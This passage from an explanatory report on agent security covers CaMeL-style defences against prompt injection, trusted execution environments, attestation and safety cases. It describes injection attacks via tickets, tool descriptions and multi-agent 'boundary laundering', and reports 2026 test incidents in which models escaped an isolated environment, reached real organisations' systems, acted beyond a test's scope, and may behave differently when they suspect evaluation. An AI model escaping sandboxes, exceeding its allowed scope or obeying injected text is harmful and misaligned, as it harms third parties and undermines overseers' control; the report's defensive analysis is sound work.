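CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before the system opens the untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

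Suppose the manager asks for help with the newest ticket. The plan might be to fetch the ticket, use the quarantined model to extract the order number and check whether the ticket reports damage, fetch the order, and refund its price if damage was reported. If the ticket contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the list isn't sent, because the plan has no email step and the quarantined model can't send email.

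The ticket can still corrupt the data, for example by supplying somebody else's order number. CaMeL therefore attaches capabilities to every value, which record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers) (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value derived from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the capabilities and allows or refuses the call. The shop's policies might refuse any refund whose recipient came from a ticket and not from the order database, or any email that would send a customer's record to someone outside the shop.

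### What CaMeL costs

Researchers mostly test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in email, banking, Slack and travel, plus attacks hidden in the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in early results. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

The number of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on whether its data policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks got through. A cautious bank might well refuse some of the tasks that CaMeL failed to complete because of the policies, such as paying a bill according to instructions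 in a file.

Other results look better but leave out the policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in groups of agents, using only its separation of planning from untrusted data. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a plan without first seeing the data.

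CaMeL also adds less protection to stronger models, at least against the published attacks. In the same study's security tests, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. With a strong model, the reason to use CaMeL is to stop attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. An attacker can keep rewording a message until a model obeys it, but with CaMeL, no rewording can add a step to a plan that is already complete.

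### Where the guarantee fails

Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL's labels can miss a leak of secret data. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, but CaMeL labels only values that change. CaMeL also lets the model retry after a failure, and each attempt can reveal a little of a secret through whether the policy blocked it. An attacker doesn't normally write CaMeL's plan, so these are probably obstacles to a proof more than easy attacks. But CaMeL's main appeal is its guarantee, and Garby and colleagues note that nobody has proved that it holds.

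They also found a stranger failure with the policies off. When the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every available tool. The plan was complete before the file was read, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents determined which branches ran.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group. In their example, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database had no effect on the first two agents. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary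 laundering".

CaMeL's successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In 949 test cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two versions is tiny on this benchmark, but an attacker who knows about the flaw in ordinary CaMeL could target it.

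CaMeLoT, one of two other successors that appeared in 2026, checks the whole plan before the first tool call. It can enforce rules about order, such as "never issue a refund before fetching the order", and it sends a faulty plan back to the model for repair. It reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies. The other six depend on facts that emerge only as the plan runs. CaMeLoT and CaMeL each blocked 17 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, so CaMeLoT isn't obviously less restrictive.

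Garby and colleagues built the other, RANDORI, on a small programming language whose security properties they proved by computer. RANDORI completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, partly because of "endorsement", which lets a plan mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so a fairer measure excludes them and gives two in 423.

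### Who writes the policy?

With CaMeL, developers have to write a policy for each tool, such as a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid or that customer records stay inside the shop. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest light checks for harmless reading, user confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks for payments and emails. This would also reduce how many confirmations people click through without reading.

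Nobody at the shop can write a policy, but a language model could. In CaMeLoT, a model can extract rules from the user's request by choosing from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary software rejects any rule that names a nonexistent tool. Because the model works from the request, a hostile ticket can't influence it. Chrome's origin limits similarly rely on a component that never reads web pages. But if the model misunderstands the manager, it may produce a valid rule that permits the wrong thing.

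The host application is the natural place to apply a policy that follows from the user's request. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe it as the last programmable control point before a tool call. The payment company is better placed to enforce limits on money, because its rules hold even if the host application is compromised. It could offer shops a few settings, such as allowing refunds only to the original card, only once per order, and only up to the price of the order. Most shops would probably keep the defaults, so the company's choice of defaults would matter more than the technology behind them.

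### When the harmful action is allowed

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan was correct, and the user had in effect authorised whatever the file said. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same failure, which its designers placed outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues call such cases the limit of this kind of defence, because blocking them would mean either judging whether the file's text is suspicious or refusing to act on files at all.

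A refund prompted by a false note can likewise satisfy every rule. Errico and colleagues describe a similar failure with no attacker, in which a helpful agent makes only permitted calls but combines them in a way that discloses private data.

Capability tokens can still limit the total loss. If the shop handles 30 complaints a day, and each token allows one refund of up to $50, a completely hijacked agent could lose up to $1,500 a day. With the original payment key, it could refund every recent order. The payment company could also enforce a daily cap of, say, $300, though that would leave honest customers waiting for their money after a bad batch of kettles.

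## What does confidential computing protect, and from whom?

Confidential computing protects an agent's code and data from whoever operates the computer it runs on. For a rented server, that means the cloud company and anyone who has broken into its systems. Confidential computing doesn't protect the agent from a malicious ticket or tool server, because the agent has to read the ticket and the server's responses.

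The shop would want confidential computing if it ran its refund agent on a rented server, because an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could otherwise copy the unrestricted payment macaroon from the server's memory.

### The malicious-host problem

Researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, which were programs that moved from one computer to another while running and took their data with them. These agents had no language models, but they acted for their owners on machines the owners didn't control.

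*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that shops for flights. The agent records the fares on United Airlines' server, then moves to American Airlines' server. American's server runs the agent's code and holds its memory, so it can raise the recorded United fares before the agent compares them. If American was likely to be cheaper, United's server could do more harm by changing the number of seats to book from two to 100, and the agent would fill American's flight with unwanted reservations.

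The researchers concluded that an agent's owner could not reliably find out whether a host had tampered with the software that runs agents, or make the host run an agent correctly. An agent also couldn't carry a secret key to use on an untrusted host, because "someone will peek". They advised owners to have important decisions made on a neutral computer.

In *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) added that a host can watch every instruction an agent executes and could change a "sell" message to "buy". An agent could try to detect tampering but couldn't prevent it, so its owner might prefer to keep it on their own machine for sensitive transactions.

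Farmer and colleagues noted one exception in a footnote. An owner with some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system can make sure that a valid version of a program is running. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán developed the hardware idea in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, proposing tamper-proof hardware to protect an agent from its host.

Sander and Tschudin (1998) disputed the general belief that private computation on someone else's machine needs special hardware, and described software-only methods for programs that compute polynomials. Later cryptographic methods can handle a much wider range of programs, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for a large language model that has to answer while somebody waits.

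Today's agents rarely move from server to server, but an agent on a rented server is in much the same position as one that has just arrived on an airline's server.

### What the hardware adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area protected by hardware so that the operating system or cloud operator cannot read or alter its code and data. The processor typically encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software from changing it. When the area starts, the hardware also measures the code by computing a fingerprint of what it has loaded. Changing even one byte of the code would change the fingerprint.

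Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check that fingerprint. The details vary by product, but a typical exchange between the shop and a protected server goes like this:

1. The shop's computer sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. Software inside the protected area creates a new pair of encryption keys and asks the processor for a report.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a fingerprint of the new public key.
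4. The shop's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. The two sides use the new keys to set up an encrypted channel, and only then does the shop send its payment key and customer records.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key's fingerprint stops an attacker from passing on a genuine report with a different key, which would let them read everything the shop sent afterwards.

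A fresh report describes only one moment, which is why ACLE-MCP did much better when it accepted only very recent attestation results. Even with a fresh report, the agent's saved data can be out of date. A dishonest cloud operator can't read the agent's encrypted notes, but may be able to replace them with last week's copy. The agent would then have no record of the refunds it has issued since, and might issue some again. Forough and colleagues warn that many TEEs provide weak protection against this kind of rollback unless developers add their own.

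### What each kind of TEE encloses

| Kind of TEE | What it encloses | Main drawbacks for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | Selected parts of one program | Too little protected memory for a whole agent, and no cover for graphics processors |
| Confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | A whole virtual machine with its own operating system | More software to trust, with little hardware separation between the programs inside |
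| Secure world (Arm TrustZone) | One fixed area on a phone or similar device | Limited memory, and few outside developers can use it |
| Realm (Arm CCA) | A virtual machine that the device can create when needed | Very new, and mostly found in research prototypes |
| Confidential GPU (NVIDIA H100) | The memory and calculations of a graphics processor | Depends on a separate TEE for the main processor |

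The smaller the protected area, the less software has to be trusted. An enclave suits a single secret, such as the shop's payment key. A confidential virtual machine makes it easier to protect the whole refund agent, because developers can move existing software into it largely unchanged, but that software keeps any flaws it already had.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covers only the main processor leaves the model's text exposed while the GPU processes it. Protecting the GPU as well seems to slow the model only slightly. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which it reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, although they note that there is little data on the largest models.

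Most businesses don't run their own model, so they send the contents of the context window to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI at every step. Running the host application in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would keep customer records from the cloud company, but the application would still send them to the model company. To keep the records private from the model company as well, it would have to use TEEs too and let customers check them.

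A 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, found that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. Most of these were still testing it, and only 18% of all those surveyed had it in production.

### Which parts of an agent existing systems protect

Forough and colleagues divide an agent into five layers: perception (what it reads), planning, memory, action and coordination with other agents. They check seven published systems against nine security goals. The counts below come from their comparison.

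| Goal | Systems with direct protection, out of 7 | Systems with partial protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep inputs secret | 3 | 1 |
| Keep the model secret | 3 | 1 |
| Run the intended code | 2 | 2 |
| Keep memory secret | 1 | 4 |
| Prevent tampering with tool calls | 2 | 0 |
| Prove who sent a message | 2 | 2 |
| Record where results came from | 2 | 2 |
| Reject stale evidence and results | 0 | 4 |
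| Resist side channels | 0 | 3 |

A side channel leaks information indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes. The counts are only a rough guide because the seven systems are examples, not a complete list. Three of the systems protect a model that answers questions and don't handle tools, which explains why the top rows look better than the middle ones.

The survey finds no deployed system that protects vector stores, the searchable databases where many agents keep long-term memory. It also finds no good way to combine attestations when one agent delegates to another, which then calls a tool server on a third machine. The shop might verify the first agent, and that agent might verify the second, but the shop still wouldn't know whether to trust the tool server.

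Even when a TEE works perfectly, the cloud operator can often observe which services the agent contacts and how often. A burst of connections to the payment company might reveal a bad batch of kettles. The operator can also slow the agent down or turn it off.

### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, one of the more complete attempts to put a tool-using agent inside a TEE. Its threat model covers an attacker who controls nearly everything in the cloud, including the hypervisor, storage and network, but excludes physical attacks, side channels and attempts to shut the service down.

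Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because the simplest design, one machine per agent, starts slowly and uses a lot of memory. It separates the agents with privilege levels built into AMD's processors. A small monitor has the most privilege, the software that manages the agents has less, and the agents and the model have the least. The model runs on a confidential GPU, so the text it processes is protected there too.

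Agents can use the network only through the managing software, which checks each tool call against a policy and records it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A policy can limit the tools, the inputs and the number of calls, so the shop could allow one refund of up to $50 per task. Omega also guards against rollback by numbering each saved record with a counter that only goes up.

Omega's attestation covers the agent code, model and policy as well as the virtual machine, so the user has evidence of which ones produced a result. The first full check took about 25 seconds, mostly to measure the model, but Omega can reuse most of those measurements. Checking a later request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also used a computer to prove that a successful check means the result came from a genuine Omega system, if the hardware's own reports are reliable.

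They tested Omega's speed on web tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| Omega compared with | Starting an agent | Memory for many agents | Time per step of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 3.3 times slower | 1.54 GiB more | 36% slower |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 65 times faster | 5.7 times less | 7% slower |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 181 times faster | 10.6 times less | 5% to 20% faster |

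According to the paper's introduction, Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments", which is hard to reconcile with a 36% slowdown against containers. Omega does well against a separate confidential machine for each agent, which is the fairer comparison for someone who needs the protection.

The tested prototype also lacked two main parts of the design, the separation by privilege level and the secure start-up process. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add no more than 0.03% to the running time. That is probably about right, but because the prototype ran without them, the experiments provide no evidence that Omega can isolate a hostile agent from other agents.

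The security tests used hostile text designed to make an agent misuse its tools in five ways, such as sending out private data or buying something twice. Without a policy, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded against the open model GPT OSS 120B. None succeeded with Omega's policies, although in one of the five categories this depended on the user refusing to confirm.

This is a good result for policies, but it provides little evidence about TEEs. The policy checker is ordinary software that would block the same calls on an unprotected server. The TEE only stops the cloud operator from switching the checker off. The researchers also wrote the attacks and the policies, so they knew what to forbid. Even when the policy blocked an attack, the agent didn't always complete its task. The agent made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without hostile text, 71% with hostile text, and 81% with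 hostile text and a policy.

### AgenTEE

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on a phone or other personal device. It puts the agent, the model and each third-party app in a separate realm, Arm's version of a confidential virtual machine. The device's ordinary operating system still allocates memory and processor time, but it can't look inside a realm. The three people who wrote the survey also worked on AgenTEE.

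Each realm starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. The realm sends an attestation to the company that owns the component it will run, and the company checks the attestation before sending the model's weights, the agent's code or anything else it wants to protect. The realms then check one another and exchange data through shared memory that the operating system can't read. A bank could therefore let its app work with another company's agent without revealing the bank's keys to that company.

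The hardware design also reduces the amount of software to trust. It removes the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines of code, from the trusted computing base and moves the security checks to a monitor of about 27,000 lines.

Abdollahi and colleagues found no commercial hardware that supports Arm's realms, so they used a prototype on an inexpensive development board. They timed a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, over nine typical queries. AgenTEE's total response time was less than 5.15% longer than with ordinary processes on the same board.

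With the larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, the chatbot took about 278 seconds to answer without protection and 290 seconds with it. The model's calculations took up nearly all of that time, so passing messages between realms added little to the total. On a faster device with a protected AI chip, the same message-passing time would be a larger share of a much shorter wait. The researchers timed only the agent and the model, not the third-party apps.

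AgenTEE protects each company's secrets from the other companies and from the device. It assumes that users trust their own device, including the ordinary operating system that passes their requests to the agent. This leaves out the untrusted software running alongside the shop manager's agent, which caused most of the problems in earlier sections. Malware on the device couldn't read the agent's memory inside its realm, but it might still capture what the manager types or send the agent its own requests. Like Omega, AgenTEE leaves physical attacks and side channels out of scope.

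### What attestation doesn't show

Attestation identifies code, but someone else has to decide whether the code is safe. The shop needs a list of acceptable measurements, presumably from the agent's maker, with a new entry for every update. If the maker's own systems have been compromised, the list may include a hostile version, which will pass every check. Forough and colleagues make the same point about a model poisoned during training, which will attest correctly and run unaltered.

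Attestation can detect a tool that has changed since the shop approved it, so it would catch a rug pull if the measurement covers the tool's description. But if the note-taking tool's description contained a false refund rule from the start, its measurement would match the approved one. Bodea and colleagues nevertheless list tool attestation as the remedy for tool poisoning and shadowing, and they left these attacks out of their tests as ones that Omega "prevents by design". Omega's policies might still block a refund based on the false rule, but a shop could write the same policy without attesting anything.

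Putting the note-taking server inside the TEE could make things worse. The server would be on the agent's side of the barrier, as in a Windows agent workspace, and the cloud company's security staff could no longer inspect the machine for malware. If the server must run there, it needs its own barrier, such as Omega's privilege levels or AgenTEE's separate realms.

According to the survey, the Model Context Protocol has no standard way for a remote tool server to prove that it runs in a TEE. One of the seven systems, AttestMCP, is a proposed extension to the protocol that lets a server sign its messages and prove what it's allowed to do.

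### False answers from outside

A protected program still depends on what is outside its boundary. Checkoway and Shacham (2013) showed in *Iago Attacks* how serious this dependence can be. They studied systems that protect a program from a malicious operating system but still let it make system calls, which are requests to the operating system for routine services such as opening a file or supplying more memory.

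Checkoway and Shacham studied a malicious operating system that couldn't read or change a program's memory and could only choose how to answer the program's requests. They found that a carefully chosen series of false answers, each a whole number, could subvert the program and even make it carry out any computation the attacker wanted. They named the attack after Iago, who ruins Othello by lying to him. The attack works because almost all programmers assume that the operating system answers correctly, since they normally have no reason to doubt it.

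Developers can reduce this risk by checking each response, or by moving much of the operating system into the protected area so that fewer requests go outside. Confidential virtual machines take the second approach. They still get their network traffic and stored files from outside, but encryption can reveal tampering with either.

The same problem is harder for an agent. A programmer can often write a rule that defines a valid answer to a system call, but no such rule exists for a supplier's price or a customer's account of a broken kettle. Encryption can show that the note-taking server reported two earlier refunds, but not that the refunds happened.

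A TEE doesn't stop prompt injection either. If text in a ticket causes the shop's model to refund the wrong customer, the protected hardware still runs the model correctly and keeps the cloud company from interfering, but it doesn't prevent the refund. Forough and colleagues say that confidential computing can't prevent the effects of prompt injection, and that an injected agent can use its own tool calls to send out the same data the TEE was hiding from the operator.

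### Leaks and physical attacks

The guarantees also depend on the hardware and on how developers use it. Researchers have found several side channels in Intel's enclaves, and Forough and colleagues say that nobody has systematically studied what a model's memory use might reveal as it writes an answer. Some systems save time by keeping only part of the model's work inside the TEE, but this is risky too. The survey describes a 2026 attack that targeted a common way of doing this and recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

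Physical access is a more awkward problem, because the TEE is supposed to keep out the cloud company that owns the machines. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on server TEEs.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Brief physical access and a device costing about $50 |
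| WireTap | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access and equipment costing about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access, administrator rights and equipment costing under $1,000 |

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. NVIDIA, whose confidential GPUs rely on the affected processors, pointed to physical security in data centres. These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, and a large cloud company probably does watch its server rooms closely. But the protection is narrower than many customers would expect, because it works much better against the cloud company's software and remote staff than against a technician standing next to the server.

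WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can forge a report for code that isn't running in a TEE. They don't need access to the shop's server, because they can extract a key from a server they buy themselves. The shop could refuse reports from any processor that isn't on its cloud company's list of machines, but it would then be trusting the company to keep that list honestly.

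## What do safety cases for agents assume about the software around them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases for agents are mostly about the model, but their conclusions also depend on the surrounding software working as expected. In 2026 that assumption proved false in some tests that AI companies ran themselves.

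### How a safety case works

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. A common format, CAE, has three layers: claims, arguments and evidence. The British research institute RISCS (2024) used CAE in its recommendations on how the UK's National Cyber Security Centre should assess products. In those recommendations, evidence supports particular claims, which support the security goals of the people who depend on the product. A safety case also states the conditions under which its argument holds, called its context.

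The maker of the shop's refund agent might write a small one:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of hostile tickets will lead to a wrongful refund |
| Evidence | In a test with 2,000 hostile tickets, the agent paid 8 |
| Argument | The test tickets were at least as deceptive as real ones, so the real rate should be no higher |
| Context | The agent uses only the ticket, order and payment servers, and only staff give it tasks |

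Then someone on the staff connects the note-taking server, whose tool description contains a false rule about refunds, and the agent starts paying far more of the hostile tickets. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the test records, because the agent did pay 8 of 2,000 in the test. But the claim is now false at this shop because the context has changed. Testing another 20,000 tickets in the original set-up would make the 0.4% estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

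The broken premise is an environmental integrity assumption, that the software around an agent has not altered what the agent reads, stores or does. Such assumptions can also become false over time. RISCS considered whether developers should have to keep their assurance documents up to date. It thought requiring this would probably discourage companies from joining a new scheme, but wanted the question to be a priority later. The question is more urgent for agents, because the author of a tool server can change its description overnight.

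### What the Common Criteria requires

Governments have long used an international standard called the Common Criteria to evaluate the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The developer lists the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the threats it should resist. A laboratory then evaluates the product.

Under the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators treat assumptions about a product's environment as true, and these are "not tested in any way". The standard's examples include users who don't write down their passwords, a computer with no connection to an untrusted network, and a workstation that runs nothing but the operating system and the evaluated application. For an agent, the last example would assume away most of the dangerous software around it. That might be reasonable for a dedicated machine in a locked room, but it would be absurd for the shop manager's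 laptop.

Several rules make it harder for developers to abuse assumptions:

- A developer may make assumptions about the environment, but never about the product's own behaviour.
- If nobody can supply evidence about a third-party component, the developer must list it as part of the environment and state that it has to work as intended.
- Some products claim strict conformance to a published set of requirements. Their developers can't add an assumption that disposes of a threat the product was supposed to handle.
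- Evaluators can identify assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product.

The result is conditional. The product counters the listed threats if the environment does its part.

The draft *Collaborative Protection Profile for Application Software* (2026) applies this approach to ordinary applications. It assumes that the product "relies upon a trustworthy computing platform with a reliable time clock". The platform includes the operating system and whatever else the application runs on. It also assumes that the user is not "willfully negligent or hostile". The staff member who connected a free note-taking tool was neither, so the shop could satisfy this assumption and still have a hostile tool server.

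A trustworthy platform can still run untrustworthy programs. The draft lists unprivileged software on the same computer as a threat because an attacker could use it to send the application malformed files or messages. That seems to cover the photo-resizing tool, which Chrome's threat model leaves out if it runs under the manager's account, but not a planted AGENTS.md file, which is well-formed text that the agent reads correctly. A laboratory looking for malformed input probably wouldn't notice anything wrong with the file.

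The profile also has to define which software is part of the product. The *Collaborative Protection Profile for Application Software* includes everything in the product's installation package. The laboratory would therefore have to evaluate a note-taking server that came with the host application, but a server the shop added later would belong to the environment. In that case, the laboratory could correctly certify the agent on the assumption that the server works as intended, but the certificate would be of little use to the shop.

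The shop could at least read the assumption. The draft also requires developers of containerized applications to list the outside services their applications depend on and explain how to configure them. A similar list would be easy to produce for an agent because the host application already keeps a registry of connected tools. The shop could compare that registry with the list in the safety case.

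### What Anthropic's risk reports argue

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case in form. It supports its assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, with eight numbered claims. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret.
- Expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.
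- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
- Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient.

The last of these claims is unusual and useful. Every safety case depends on its writers having thought of the right dangers, and Anthropic treats this as a claim that needs an argument rather than an assumption.

In its April assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the danger as a model using powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. When a hostile tool server misleads the shop's agent, the model is closer to a victim than an attacker. All eight claims could be true and the shop could still lose money to a false refund rule, because the argument addresses a different and much larger harm.

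Anthropic also puts more weight on its own use of the models than on its customers' use, arguing in part that catastrophic harm is less likely from outside use than from internal use. The shop would need a separate safety case for its refunds.

The argument about misalignment still depends on ordinary software. Anthropic's safeguards include automated monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes. A monitor can only catch what reaches it, and a sandbox has to be configured correctly. Anthropic lists four main limitations of its argument, all of which concern the models. They might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic thinks, change suddenly as they grow, recognise tests more often, or have harmful tendencies that are harder to find. An appendix discusses the limitations of monitoring.

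Anthropic's system cards cover third-party content through tests of how well models resist prompt injection. The card for Mythos 5.1 groups these tests with others on malicious coding, influence operations and misuse of agents that control computers. Such tests are good evidence of how a model reacts to hostile text, but they can't show that the host application on a customer's laptop is intact, which would require inspecting the laptop.

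### Test environments that went wrong

Companies test a model's hacking skills by asking it to attack a simulated network, usually with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The testers need to know which real systems the model can reach, and several times in 2026 they got this wrong.

| Tester | Intended internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using an outside partner's environment | None | Claude models had access anyway and got into real organisations' systems in four incidents |
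| OpenAI | None, the environment was isolated | Models broke out through a previously unknown flaw and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Allowed | Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations |

OpenAI's disclosure of its incident on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). According to the second report, the instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the fault to the outside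 partner's environment. Like the shop, Anthropic was relying on software that somebody else had set up.

Each of the three testers needed a different fix. Anthropic's assumption that the model had no internet access was false from the start, and trying to reach an outside address would have exposed the mistake. That check might not have helped OpenAI, because its environment could have passed before the models found a way out. The UK institute relied on the model to stay within its task and never assumed that it was offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that deliberate internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

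The environment also affects what testers can conclude about a model from a test. A model that breaks into what it believes is a simulated company has done what the testers asked. It is much more worrying if the model realises the company is real and carries on. Both cases could leave the same sequence of commands in the log, so investigators also need evidence of what the model believed about its surroundings.

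### Whether the logs are complete

Anthropic's review illustrates how hard it is to know that a set of logs is complete. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident, from January.

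Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier search provided. But the wider search covered only the transcripts in the collection, and the initial scan could have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs.

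The missing transcripts were found because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to outside reviewers. This is a good reason for outside review, even if the reviewers find nothing themselves.

Even complete logs don't help if nobody acts on them. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar writes that an internal OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May. OpenAI has acknowledged that nobody escalated its significance. Casar asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff must report incidents to leadership, affected parties and the government.

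Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to the disclosures about cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change seems sensible, because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt how well it understood its own tests, even though they didn't refute the written argument. The new rating was provisional, because Anthropic didn't publish its assessment of the UK institute's transcripts until October.

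### Whether deployment matches testing

Differences between testing and deployment can make test results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. If those safeguards work, the deployed agent should be safer than the tests suggest. Anthropic discloses this difference, so readers can allow for it.

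An unnoticed difference is more dangerous when the deployed system has fewer safeguards than the safety case assumes. The Next Web reports that one way of reaching Anthropic's models was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights or customer data. But a safety case that relied on the filters would have been wrong for that route during those two weeks, even if every test of the filters was accurate.

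The text a host application supplies can also change the result. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its own chat service, the service's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The shop's agent probably runs in another company's host application, which may supply different instructions, so the shop can't assume the same improvement.

A subtler difference is that the model may notice it is in a test. Anthropic measures this by having an investigator examine the model's internal states in each test transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this belief seems to have shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that reached 6 has risen with recent models:

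| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The results overstate the model's safety if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and understate it if it takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

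The software around the agent is probably one of the clues that it is being tested. A test inbox with twelve emails doesn't look much like a real person's. Testers could make the environment more realistic by connecting it to real services, but the UK institute's test shows that this is dangerous. A detailed copy of a real system would be a better compromise, although it costs more to build and may still differ from the original in ways that matter.

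### Who is responsible for the tools?

Product documentation often leaves the final judgement to the user. On its page about agents in Windows, Microsoft warns that hostile text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions. It recommends that people read the page and understand the security implications before they enable an agent. The setting is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer, so the person at risk may not have read the warning.

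When researchers report attacks from untrusted tools or files, companies often reply that someone else is responsible. Earlier sections described several of these replies.

| Who replied | What they left out | Reason | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Poisoned tool descriptions | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplied | The developer who uses the library |
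| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Hostile tool servers | The documentation describes servers as trusted | The developer who chooses the servers |
| Maintainers of MCP's software kit | Rug pulls | Protection comes from reviewing tool calls | The host application |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for their coding agents | Later changes to a trusted folder | The user chose to trust the folder | The user |
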